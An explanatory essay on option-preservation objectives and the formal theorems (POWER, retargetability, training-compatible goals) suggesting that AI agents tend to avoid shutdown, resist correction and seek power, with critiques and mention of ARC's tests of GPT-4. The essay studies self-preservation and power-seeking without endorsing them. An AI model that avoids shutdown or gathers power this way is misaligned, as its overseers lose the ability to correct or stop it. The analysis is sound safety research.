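# Option preservation objectives and power-seeking in AI agents

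## What it means to reward an agent for keeping options open

An option preservation objective gives an AI agent a reward, penalty or constraint that depends on how many future options remain open, and for whom. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer. An option is an outcome or course of events that someone can still bring about from the present state. Designers propose such objectives because they can rarely specify everything they want from an agent, and they hope that keeping many outcomes within reach will keep the right one available.

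Rewarding an agent for keeping its own options open appears to reward it for seeking power. Researchers define power-seeking as choosing actions that lead to states from which the agent can achieve a wider range of goals. An older worry about advanced AI is that capable agents will hold on to their options in this way, by gathering resources, resisting correction and avoiding shutdown.

### A robot at a fork

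Most work on this subject models decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. For example, a warehouse robot at a fork can wait there, go left into a bay where a technician switches it off for good, or go right into a workshop through a door that locks behind it. From the workshop, it can move to a storeroom and back any number of times. The model has four states: fork, off, workshop and storeroom. Every action works in this version, but in a more realistic one the wheels sometimes slip, and "go right" leads to the workshop only nine times in ten.

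The off state is terminal, meaning that every action taken there keeps the agent in it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a similarly shaped small world, with a terminal state beside a left and a right branch.

A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards it brings, with later rewards counting for less. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now, 0.81 if it comes two steps from now, and so on. Suppose the designers give the robot a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the storeroom and nothing anywhere else. If it goes right, continues to the storeroom and stays there, it arrives on the second step and collects 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which adds up to 8.1. Waiting or going to the bay brings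 no reward. Going to the storeroom and staying there is therefore the optimal policy, since no other policy brings more expected reward. If the designers reward the workshop instead, the robot stops there and collects 9. If they reward the off state, it turns left and also collects 9.

The discount rate can change the answer. Suppose the off state gives a reward of 0.95 per step and the storeroom gives 1. At a rate of 0.9, the robot goes left because the bay is one step nearer, which makes its total discounted reward 8.55 rather than 8.1. At 0.99, it goes right, for a total of about 98 rather than 94. The closer the rate is to 1, the less a detour matters, and the more an agent's choice depends on which states it can reach at all.

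Both branches of the fork are irreversible, but one closes off more states than the other. The robot can reach any of the four states from the fork, two from the workshop, and only one from the off state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same contrast in its account of Turner's example, where the agent cannot leave any room it enters, but has more to do in the right-hand room than in the left-hand one, and nothing to do after shutdown.

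Even a small chance of an irreversible step matters to an agent that runs for a long time. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without being reset, defines irreversible states as those from which no permitted sequence of actions leads back to the starting conditions. An agent's chance of having avoided these states is the product of its chances of avoiding them at each step. If the risk is 1% per step, that chance falls to about 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500.

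### Final and instrumental goals

The designers gave the storeroom robot no reward for running, and it avoids the bay only because it can't collect anything in the storeroom while it is off. Staying on is therefore what *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls an instrumental goal, which an agent wants because it helps the agent reach something else, rather than a final goal, which the agent wants for its own sake. The paper argues that an agent that places no final value on its survival would still value it instrumentally under a fairly wide range of conditions.

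*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a short proof of this point. It models shutdown as an action after which every reward is zero, so an optimal agent declines that action whenever continuing is worth strictly more than zero. The condition matters because a robot that loses 1 for every step it runs would go straight to the bay, by the same reasoning that keeps the storeroom robot out of it.

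Keeping options open is an instrumental goal. It helps the agent achieve its other goals, and the agent has reason to stop once the options no longer help. An option preservation objective makes keeping options open a final goal, or part of one.

### What an irreversible choice costs

Designers usually want an agent to keep options open because they may have given it the wrong goal. The researcher Alex Turner told AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that he had in mind an agent that starts on the goal its designers gave it, makes a mistake and receives a correction. This works well only if the agent has not already wrecked something the corrected goal needs. For example, a robot told to cross a room might be able to either push a box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path around it. If its instructions do not mention the box, the robot will take the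 longer path only if it has some general reason to leave things recoverable.

AI companies give similar reasons for caution. Anthropic holds that humanity can get some of the transition to powerful AI wrong but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, recommends controlling side effects to limit the damage when an assistant understands a task but carries it out badly, and asking the user questions when the intent is unclear. Neither company describes a formula that counts options. But asking first is a way to learn before acting, and in 1974 economists worked out how to value the chance to do that.

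Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and, independently, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied decisions about land use. A forest can be turned into a farm or a road at any time, but the old forest does not come back, and its value is uncertain. Both papers showed that the ordinary method of comparing average costs with average benefits can lead to the wrong decision in such cases. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

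In one example, developing a site now is worth 12, while developing it later is worth 10 because of the delay. If the site is left as it is, it will turn out to be worth either 20 or 0, with equal probability.

A planner who expects to learn nothing by waiting develops the site now, which is worth 12. If she waited, she could preserve the site, which is worth 10 on average, or develop it later, which is also worth 10.

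Now suppose a survey will reveal the site's value before the later date. The planner will preserve the site if it turns out to be worth 20, and develop it, for 10, if it turns out to be worth nothing. Waiting is then worth 15, the average of 20 and 10, so she should wait. The planner who developed at once gave up the chance to decide after the survey, which her calculation left out.

The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to the value of waiting, here 15 − 10 = 5. With P for the uncertain value of the preserved site and D for the value of developing later, it is

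$$\mathbb{E}\max(P, D) - \max(\mathbb{E}P, D).$$

The first term is the average value when the agent can make the best choice in each case, and the second is the highest average value it can get from a single choice applied to every case. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves without assuming risk aversion that the difference is never negative.

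By waiting, the planner gives up 12 to get 15, so her net gain is 3, not 5. Investment theorists, following the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, call this net gain the option value. Fisher took it to be the same quantity as the 5, but Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that the two differ in general, though they sometimes coincide. Usage remains unsettled. In the *Quasi-option value* chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, the OECD prefers a definition that gives 3 in this case. The distinction matters for the decision. If developing now were worth 16, the survey would still add 5 to the value of waiting, but waiting would be a mistake because it would yield only 15.

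### Where the value of an option ends

In all of this, options have value because of what the planner will learn. If the site's possible values change from 20 and 0 to 12 and 8, the quasi-option value falls from 5 to 1. If they change to 20 and 12, it falls to zero, because she would preserve the site on either result. Fisher states that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker will learn by waiting. The OECD chapter concludes that there is nothing to gain from delay if the ignorance is permanent.

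Waiting also doesn't always leave things as they are. The same chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, but also can't recover the ice that melts while they wait for better science. For some sites, the only way to learn more is to build on part of them, which weakens or reverses the case for delay.

In the economists' argument, the planner's option is valuable because she can use it, so she keeps it open only until the survey is in and then uses it. An agent rewarded for open options as such has no comparable point at which to stop preserving them.

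Suppose an agent manages the site, and its designers have added a bonus of 2 for every year in which both uses remain possible. The survey shows that the preserved site is worth nothing, while developing it is worth 10. At a discount rate of 0.9, 10 next year is worth 9 today, so the agent loses 1 and gains 2 by waiting a year. The same is true every year, so the agent never builds. A bonus below 1 would not have this effect, so the outcome depends on how much weight the designers give to options. If the robot at the fork earns reward only for the number of states it can still reach, it does best to stay there forever, because it can reach four states from the fork and fewer from anywhere else.

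There is still a case for an open-ended reward. A survey ends, but what people want keeps changing, so an agent that serves them over decades may always have more to learn. A standing reward for options might then be a fair proxy for the value of learning. It would still be only a proxy, because the planner's 5 came from specific uncertainties and specific later choices, and a count of reachable states includes neither.

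### Reward, penalty and constraint

A designer can put options into an objective in several ways, and they do not behave alike.

One way to keep options open is to reward an agent for the options available to people or to itself. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design a robot that has no task of its own and steers towards states in which people can attain a wide range of possible goals. Other researchers have rewarded agents for their own empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Both approaches reward the agent for creating options as well as for keeping them.

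Another approach is to keep the task reward and subtract something when options disappear. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a study of robots that learn with little supervision, uses a simple version in which the agent collects its ordinary reward as long as the next state is reversible. Once it enters an irreversible state, it receives slightly less than the lowest ordinary reward at every step. If ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1, that might be −0.1 a step. The penalty generally makes actions that lead into a trap worth less than actions that avoid it. But the off state at the fork is also a trap, so if the designers label it irreversible, they give the robot a reason to avoid shutdown that is unrelated to its task.

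The version Turner describes on AXRP is more general. It penalizes the agent for any change in how well it could pursue a set of other, randomly generated goals, compared with a baseline of doing nothing.

A constraint rules out some policies altogether. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the running example of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover by itself from a crash. The designers choose a home state and a probability, and the helicopter may follow only policies that leave it able to return home with at least that probability whenever someone ends the experiment. It follows whichever of these policies is best for exploring. A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a constraint. This makes constraints rigid. If the warehouse robot's home state were the fork and it could not return from either branch, it could only wait.

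Each of these forms must also specify whose options it counts. Heitzig and Potham point out that the best-known penalties measure what an action rules out from the agent's perspective, not from people's. This is partly for convenience, since a designer knows what actions a robot can take. Turner agreed on AXRP that this was a large part of the reason, and said he did not know how to deal with the difficulties of measuring a human's options. He added, as a partial defence, that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose.

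At the fork, counting the robot's options and counting people's options can favour different choices. If the robot goes right, the door locks behind it, and it can still reach two states, but the technician can no longer switch it off. If it goes left, the technician shuts it down, which leaves the robot with no options and means nobody can send it to fetch anything. Whether a count of people's options favours shutdown therefore depends on what else the technician might want.

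This leaves three questions. The first is whether agents keep their options open even when they aren't rewarded for it. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to do so. The second is whether rewarding agents for keeping options open makes them seek more power than they otherwise would. If it does, the third is whether rewarding them for preserving people's options instead of their own solves the problem, or whether an agent needs power of its own to protect people's options.

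## What the theorems prove about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open. If one action leaves more outcomes within reach than another, it leaves the best outcome within reach for more reward functions. To make this exact, they define what an agent can do from a state, how to measure power, and what "most reward functions" means.

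### What an agent can do from a state

The visit distribution records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. For a policy π that starts in state s at discount rate γ, it is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's state at step t and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other.

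If the warehouse robot starts at the fork, goes right through the workshop to the storeroom and stays there, its visit distribution at a discount rate of 0.9 is 1 for the fork, 0.9 for the workshop, 8.1 for the storeroom and 0 for the off state. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward, so a reward of 1 in the storeroom and 0 elsewhere gives 8.1, as before.

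An agent's options at a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there. The off state has one option, because the robot stays there whatever it does. The workshop has three: the robot can stay, move to the storeroom and stay there, or go back and forth. Going back and forth is never the only best choice, because a robot that prefers one room should settle in it. Turner and colleagues call this kind of option dominated, and several of their results exclude dominated options.

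### POWER

Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the value of the best policy from state $s$ under reward function $R$ and discount factor $\gamma$. If this value is high for many different reward functions, an agent in $s$ can achieve many different goals. A natural measure of power is therefore the average of $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

This average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the visit distribution's entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). POWER corrects both:

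$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, whose discounted weights γ + γ² + ... add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front rescales those weights to add up to 1, so POWER is an average reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards.

Suppose each state's reward in the paper's small example world is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the terminal state, the agent collects the same reward forever, so POWER is the average value of one draw, 1/2. In the right branch, as in the robot's workshop, the agent can settle in either of two states. It picks the better one, so POWER is the average value of the higher of two draws, 2/3.

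The left branch also has a pair of states, but the agent can settle in only one of them and must leave the other as soon as it arrives. Starting from the state where it can settle, it can choose the better of the two on the first, third and fifth steps, and so on. On the steps between, it is back where it started, whichever it prefers. POWER is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{2},$$

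which is about 0.588 at a discount rate of 0.9.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The comparison depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. If every reward function in $\mathcal{D}$ gives 1 to the off state and 0 to every other state, the off state has the greatest possible POWER, and a robot that heads for the technician is seeking POWER.

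The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for any goal. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some choice of ticket wins. An appendix to the paper instead uses the best policy the agent knows, so an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving. In its example, an agent could in principle reach five end states, but two of them can be reached only through a pair of actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. With uniform rewards, the agent's power is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can find three of the end states, and 5/6 once it can find all five.

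### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" cannot be a plain count. Turner and colleagues instead take one reward function at a time and form its orbit, the set of all reward functions made by permuting its rewards among the states. They then count how many members of the orbit favour each action.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 to one of the robot's four states and 0 to the rest. Its orbit has four members, one for each state that could get the 1. The robot should turn right for two of them, the ones that reward the workshop and the storeroom. It should turn left only for the one that rewards the off state, and wait for the one that rewards the fork.

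A statement holds for most reward functions, in this sense, if the count gives the same result in every orbit. Ties are allowed, so this guarantees only that the reward functions that strictly favour the smaller branch never outnumber those that strictly favour the larger one. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, which removes the dependence on $\mathcal{D}$. The off state has more POWER than the workshop under some distributions, but those distributions are not a majority in any orbit.

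The count gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to write down some permutations than others and usually try to specify a good one.

### The proof by swapping

If a reward function makes going left strictly better for the robot than going right, the off state must have a higher reward than the workshop. Otherwise, the robot could do at least as well by going right and stopping in the workshop.

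If we swap the rewards of the off state and the workshop, going right becomes strictly better than going left. The robot can now go right, stop in the workshop, and earn what it used to earn by going left. Going left now earns only what stopping in the workshop used to earn, which was less.

Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so the swap can never turn two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

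The argument does not work in reverse, because right has an extra option. A reward of 1 in the storeroom favours right, and it still does after the off state is swapped with the workshop.

### From one swap to the general results

The general results extend from the robot's two branches to any two sets of options. Set A contains a copy of set B if swapping states turns every option in B into an option in A.

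By Proposition 6.6, if the options at one state contain a copy of the undominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most bounded reward distributions, at every discount rate. If the first state also has an undominated option left over, then it is false that the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most of these distributions, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

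Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and b, where the options that remain after a contain a copy of those that remain after b. If the agent cannot return to its starting point after b, then a tends to leave it with at least as much POWER as b does. If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them, then a also tends to be optimal at least as often as b. The robot's fork meets both conditions, and the result there is strict because going right keeps an extra option, the storeroom.

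Turner and colleagues apply the same proposition to a robot crossing a room with a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would only remove options. So the proposition predicts some of the care that designers want from an option preservation objective, and it predicts shutdown avoidance for the same reason.

These two propositions hold at every discount rate, but their conditions on the environment are strict, because the copy has to match step for step. If the robot had to pass through a corridor, where it could not stop, before reaching the workshop, it would receive the workshop's reward one step later, so the swap with the off state would no longer work.

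Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing because it applies to an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1. That average depends on the pattern the agent ends up in, meaning how often it visits each state over an unlimited time. The theorem covers two sets of patterns that the agent can reach, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. If the states in these patterns do not appear in any other undominated pattern, then for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain an optimal pattern.

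Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere else. If it can reach two others, the tendency is strict.

Designers often model shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave. By the corollary, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up elsewhere. They could still pass through a state they can leave, but they can avoid ending up in a terminal state only by never entering it, so they tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into the ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other patterns. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour escape, including many unrelated to the usual score.

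The robot can reach the most states from the fork, and the fork is also one of the states where it could stay forever, so the corollary implies that most goals make the robot leave it. An agent with an ordinary goal keeps its options open on the way to something and then gives them up. No theorem here predicts that it will stay at the fork forever, the way the robot rewarded for open options did.

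### What the 2021 paper leaves unproved

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent always knows what state it is in. The shutdown result assumes a discount rate of exactly 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at 1 still does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the question of whether the same actions also remain optimal to future work.

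The paper conjectures that at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents in the environment. None of the theorems proves this claim, which is the one that worries people most. The model treats the technician at the fork as part of the environment, with no goals that the robot could frustrate. The paper says plainly that it has no formal account yet of if, when or why agents that seek POWER disempower others.

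In his dissertation, Turner (2022) goes further and suggests that an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with people's. This claim about likelihood follows from a count of permutations only if designers are about as likely to end up with one permutation as another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which calls Turner's framework the Orbital Markov Model, disputes that it supports conclusions about catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) rebuilds the idea of power as a convergent goal in a more abstract decision-theoretic setting.

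Optimal policies also do not always seek POWER. In the paper's counterexample, an agent can go north or north-east. From the northern state it can settle in any of three places, and from the north-eastern state in only two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate of 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour unless the best place is the one the agent cannot reach by going north-east. The two measures can differ because POWER averages how well an agent could do across goals, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals it is best for.

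When the branches of a fork lead to entirely separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other, the branch with the larger set tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, which is where designers most want an agent to be careful.

### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument does not require optimality. This matters because real agents rarely find optimal policies, so a theorem about optimal policies alone might have little bearing on them.

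Suppose Pac-Man's game can end in three ways: a ghost kills him immediately, or he escapes and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a player who maximises utility runs into the ghost. If death swaps values with either fruit, the player escapes and gets that fruit instead. Each utility function that favours death can be changed in this way into two that favour survival, and four of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 favour survival.

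What drives this is a property of the decision rule that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. A rule takes in a parameter, such as a list of utilities, and gives a probability for each outcome. It is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if permuting the parameter can turn a choice of A into a choice of B. It is retargetable in n ways if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

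- each one reverses the choice whenever the rule favours A;
- each one yields a parameter that the designers could actually have used;
- no two of them ever yield the same parameter.

By the theorem, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit then favour B as favour A. The rule therefore favours B in at least n/(n + 1) of the cases where it favours either. The 2021 paper left open whether a million swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and this result shows that they do. For example, if going right offers 500 copies of what going left offers, right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

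Many decision rules are retargetable. A player who always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also survives in four of the six cases. One who picks at random survives two times in three, whatever the utilities. A satisficer chooses at random among the outcomes above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it is sure to survive in the two cases where death is worth 0 and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. The result extends to any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, as long as the larger set contains n copies of the smaller and the swaps leave the full set of outcomes unchanged. The theorem does not apply to a rule that always picks the ghost, because that rule is not retargetable.

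The theorem is broad enough to count the random player as tending to seek power, even though that player would make no effort to get past someone who blocked its way. The theorem shows which outcomes more parameter settings lead to, but not how hard the agent would work to reach them.

The tendency to keep options open also depends on whether the parameter attaches rewards to actions or to states. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. A rule that chooses its first move by rewards attached to the moves favours one of the four fatal moves at least four times as often as the ladder. A rule that chooses by rewards attached to later game states tends to climb down, because a living player can reach more of those states. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first kind of rule as less worrying,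 but also less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that more capable training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. A method that can explore three more rooms can find a sword as well as a key. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Methods that explore the whole level have even more outcomes to choose from. They suggest that training real-world agents will produce power-seeking once the training is good enough, but they label this as speculation. They do not yet know how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

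### Agents that learn a goal in training

Both papers count across all permutations of a reward function, but training does not give an agent an arbitrary permutation. It rewards behaviour that designers like, which rules out most goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the tendency to seek power persists among the remaining goals.

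The training-compatible goal set contains all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the agent is trained with a reward for reaching a coin that always lies at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both goals that fit this training. When testers place the coin elsewhere, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

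Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where one action is certain to shut it down. They assume that neither the shutdown state nor any other state the agent can reach from the new one came up in training. Changing the rewards of these unfamiliar states does not change the rewards the agent received in training, so they treat every permutation of the unfamiliar states' rewards as equally compatible with the agent's behaviour. This lets them apply the counting argument again to these states.

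The swap works a little differently here because the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in the 2021 model it collects that reward forever. The agent can still return repeatedly to certain other states, called recurrent states. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5, and a recurrent state gives 1 per visit and allows the equivalent of four visits after discounting. The agent chooses shutdown, which gives 5 in total rather than 4. Swapping the two rewards raises the recurrent state's total to 20 and lowers shutdown's to 1, so the agent avoids shutdown.

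The swap works for any recurrent state that is worth more than one discounted visit. If the discount rate is high enough, this includes every recurrent state the agent can reach. If the swap works for n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this requires. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from the compatible set. The number of states and actions must be finite, the discount rate must be high, and rewards must never be negative. The last condition excludes agents like the robot that gets a reward of -1 for every step it runs and so heads straight for the bay.

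Two of the assumptions seem especially strong. The first is that the agent can't reach any familiar state from the new one. A robot that avoids being switched off in its usual warehouse would normally go back to places it knows, where training has shaped what it does. The second is that the agent's goal is chosen at random. Training methods may favour some compatible goals over others, and if they favour goals that lead the agent to accept shutdown, the probability of avoiding shutdown is no longer n/(n + 1). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues more generally that formal arguments about shutdown need substantial further assumptions before they support claims of existential risk. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more sympathetic to the theorems but makes a similar point about this one, which it says replaces the idealisation that agents are optimal with the idealisation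 that they acquire some goal consistent with their training.

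## How much the theorems predict about actual agents

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions, and cites results like Turner and colleagues' as a reason to test a real model. In preliminary tests, ARC, an outside safety group, found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself to new servers, acquiring resources, and avoiding shutdown.

A theorem about most reward functions is a reasonable cue to run a test. To predict that a particular agent will seek power over people, one needs a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

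1. In the situations the agent will face, most goals make it best to keep options open.
2. The agent pursues a goal, and its goal is probably like most goals in this respect.
3. In those situations, keeping options open means gaining power over people.
4. The agent will take that power despite the costs, the risks and anything else it values.

The theorems bear directly only on the claim about most goals, and they establish it only for some environments.

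### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

Turner and colleagues' count depends on how a model divides the world into states. Thorstad shows this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, where the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave the network. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions make entering it optimal. The states inside can be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

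The same thing can happen at the warehouse robot's fork. If the left branch leads to a bay with 100 parking spaces, the robot may be able to move between them but never leave the bay. Giving a reward of 1 to a single state then favours the left branch for 100 choices of that state and the right branch for two. When the left branch led to just one off state, the reward favoured the left for one choice and the right for two.

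Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If agents would head for Dreamland, designers can remove the danger by building it. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as one, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. That would also undermine the argument, based on counting states, that agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

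A defender of the theorems can reply that useful goals concern the outside world. A robot that fetches parts can use a workshop and a storeroom, but it gains nothing from a choice of parking spaces. On this view, we should count only the differences that an agent's goal might plausibly depend on, and shutdown offers few of those. This may well be right, but it assumes something about what agents want, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to hold without such an assumption.

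In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were chosen at random. He assigns each possible course of history an independent random value, with the same average for all. The histories include the agent's own actions, so it might prefer a history in which it never took power to one in which it did, even if everything else turned out the same.

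For a single choice between two acts, he finds no bias, because the possible desires are symmetric. If an agent's desires favour one act, reflecting each value around the average turns every like into an equally strong dislike, and every dislike into a like. The reflected desires favour the other act and are just as likely.

Biases appear when the agent has more than two acts to choose from, or several choices in a row. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. For example, two acts might each lead to a guaranteed outcome, while a third tosses a coin between two other outcomes. The value of the toss is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it is extreme less often, and the toss is less often the best or the worst act. If the outcomes' values follow a normal distribution, each guaranteed act is best about 35% of the time and the toss about 30%.

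Another bias is towards preserving desires. In Gallow's example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. The agent keeps its desires in two of the three possible histories. If the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, the best history is one of those two two-thirds of the time.

The remaining bias, towards choices that leave more options open later, comes closest to Turner and colleagues' results. If an agent can either take one prize now or wait and choose among four others, its favourite of the five is among the later four 80% of the time, so it usually waits.

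This bias toward more choices can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance, because positions with more choices are often less predictable. Suppose one branch offers two certain outcomes, and the other offers three gambles, each spread evenly over a great many outcomes. Whatever the agent wants, each gamble is worth close to the average outcome. At least one of the two certain outcomes is better than average three times in four, so the agent prefers the branch with fewer options nearly that often. This is consistent with the theorems, because the gambles are not copies of the certain outcomes.

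A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that his models leave out the actions people worry about, such as acquiring resources or better technology. The commenter argued that in a long game, most random goals would lead an agent to gain control early and use it later. Gallow replied that more plans begin with such a step, but that each leaves more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

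He also points out that a bias towards later choices is not a bias towards survival. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks one plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

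Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares positions by the lotteries they make available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries. Tarsney also considers agents with random goals, but he assumes less about them than Gallow does. He assumes that every permutation of a goal is equally likely, that no range of goals has zero probability, and that agents are almost never indifferent between all outcomes. He then asks which of two positions such an agent would choose, and accepts only answers that hold for every distribution over goals that meets these conditions.

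There are several ways to make "wider" exact, and the strength of the result depends on which one is used.

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses | Tarsney's term |
|---|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and more | More likely to take it than not | Strict convergence |
| All the other position's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | Almost certain to take it | Absolute convergence |
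| A copy of the other position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to take it as not | Weak convergence |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on it in every direction | More likely to take it than not | Strict convergence |

Survival usually meets the first definition. An agent that has shut down has only one lottery available, and if we idealise a little, an agent that survives can get the same lottery by doing nothing. An all-purpose resource such as money might meet the second definition, if it raises the agent's chances of success whatever the agent's goal is.

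An action that offers a relabelled copy of another action's lotteries, plus additional ones, may not attract more agents. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which swaps the first two probabilities, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. These two preferences are equally likely, so agents are as likely to go up as down, even though going down offers more lotteries.

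Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so often none of these definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one random agents will tend to choose. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between ruling one out, which leaves the other three equally likely, and raising one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. If the agent likes three outcomes and hates the fourth, it does better to rule out the fourth. If it likes only one, it does better to raise that one's probability to 1/2, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3. So the kind of power an agent wants depends on whether it is easy or hard to please. Counting permutations cannot show which kind agents will tend to want, because permuting the goal of an agent that is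 easy to please never produces the goal of one that is hard to please.

### Is an actual agent's goal like most goals?

An agent acts on its own goal, not on permutations of it, so Thorstad calls facts about permuted goals "motivationally inert". These facts would help predict an agent's behaviour if the agent could easily have ended up with any of the permuted goals, but he sees little reason to think this is true of an agent that can learn values.

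His example is a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make him rob her. If he could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500, then 18 of the 24 permutations of his values favour a crime, but that gives us no reason to think he is 75% likely to commit one.

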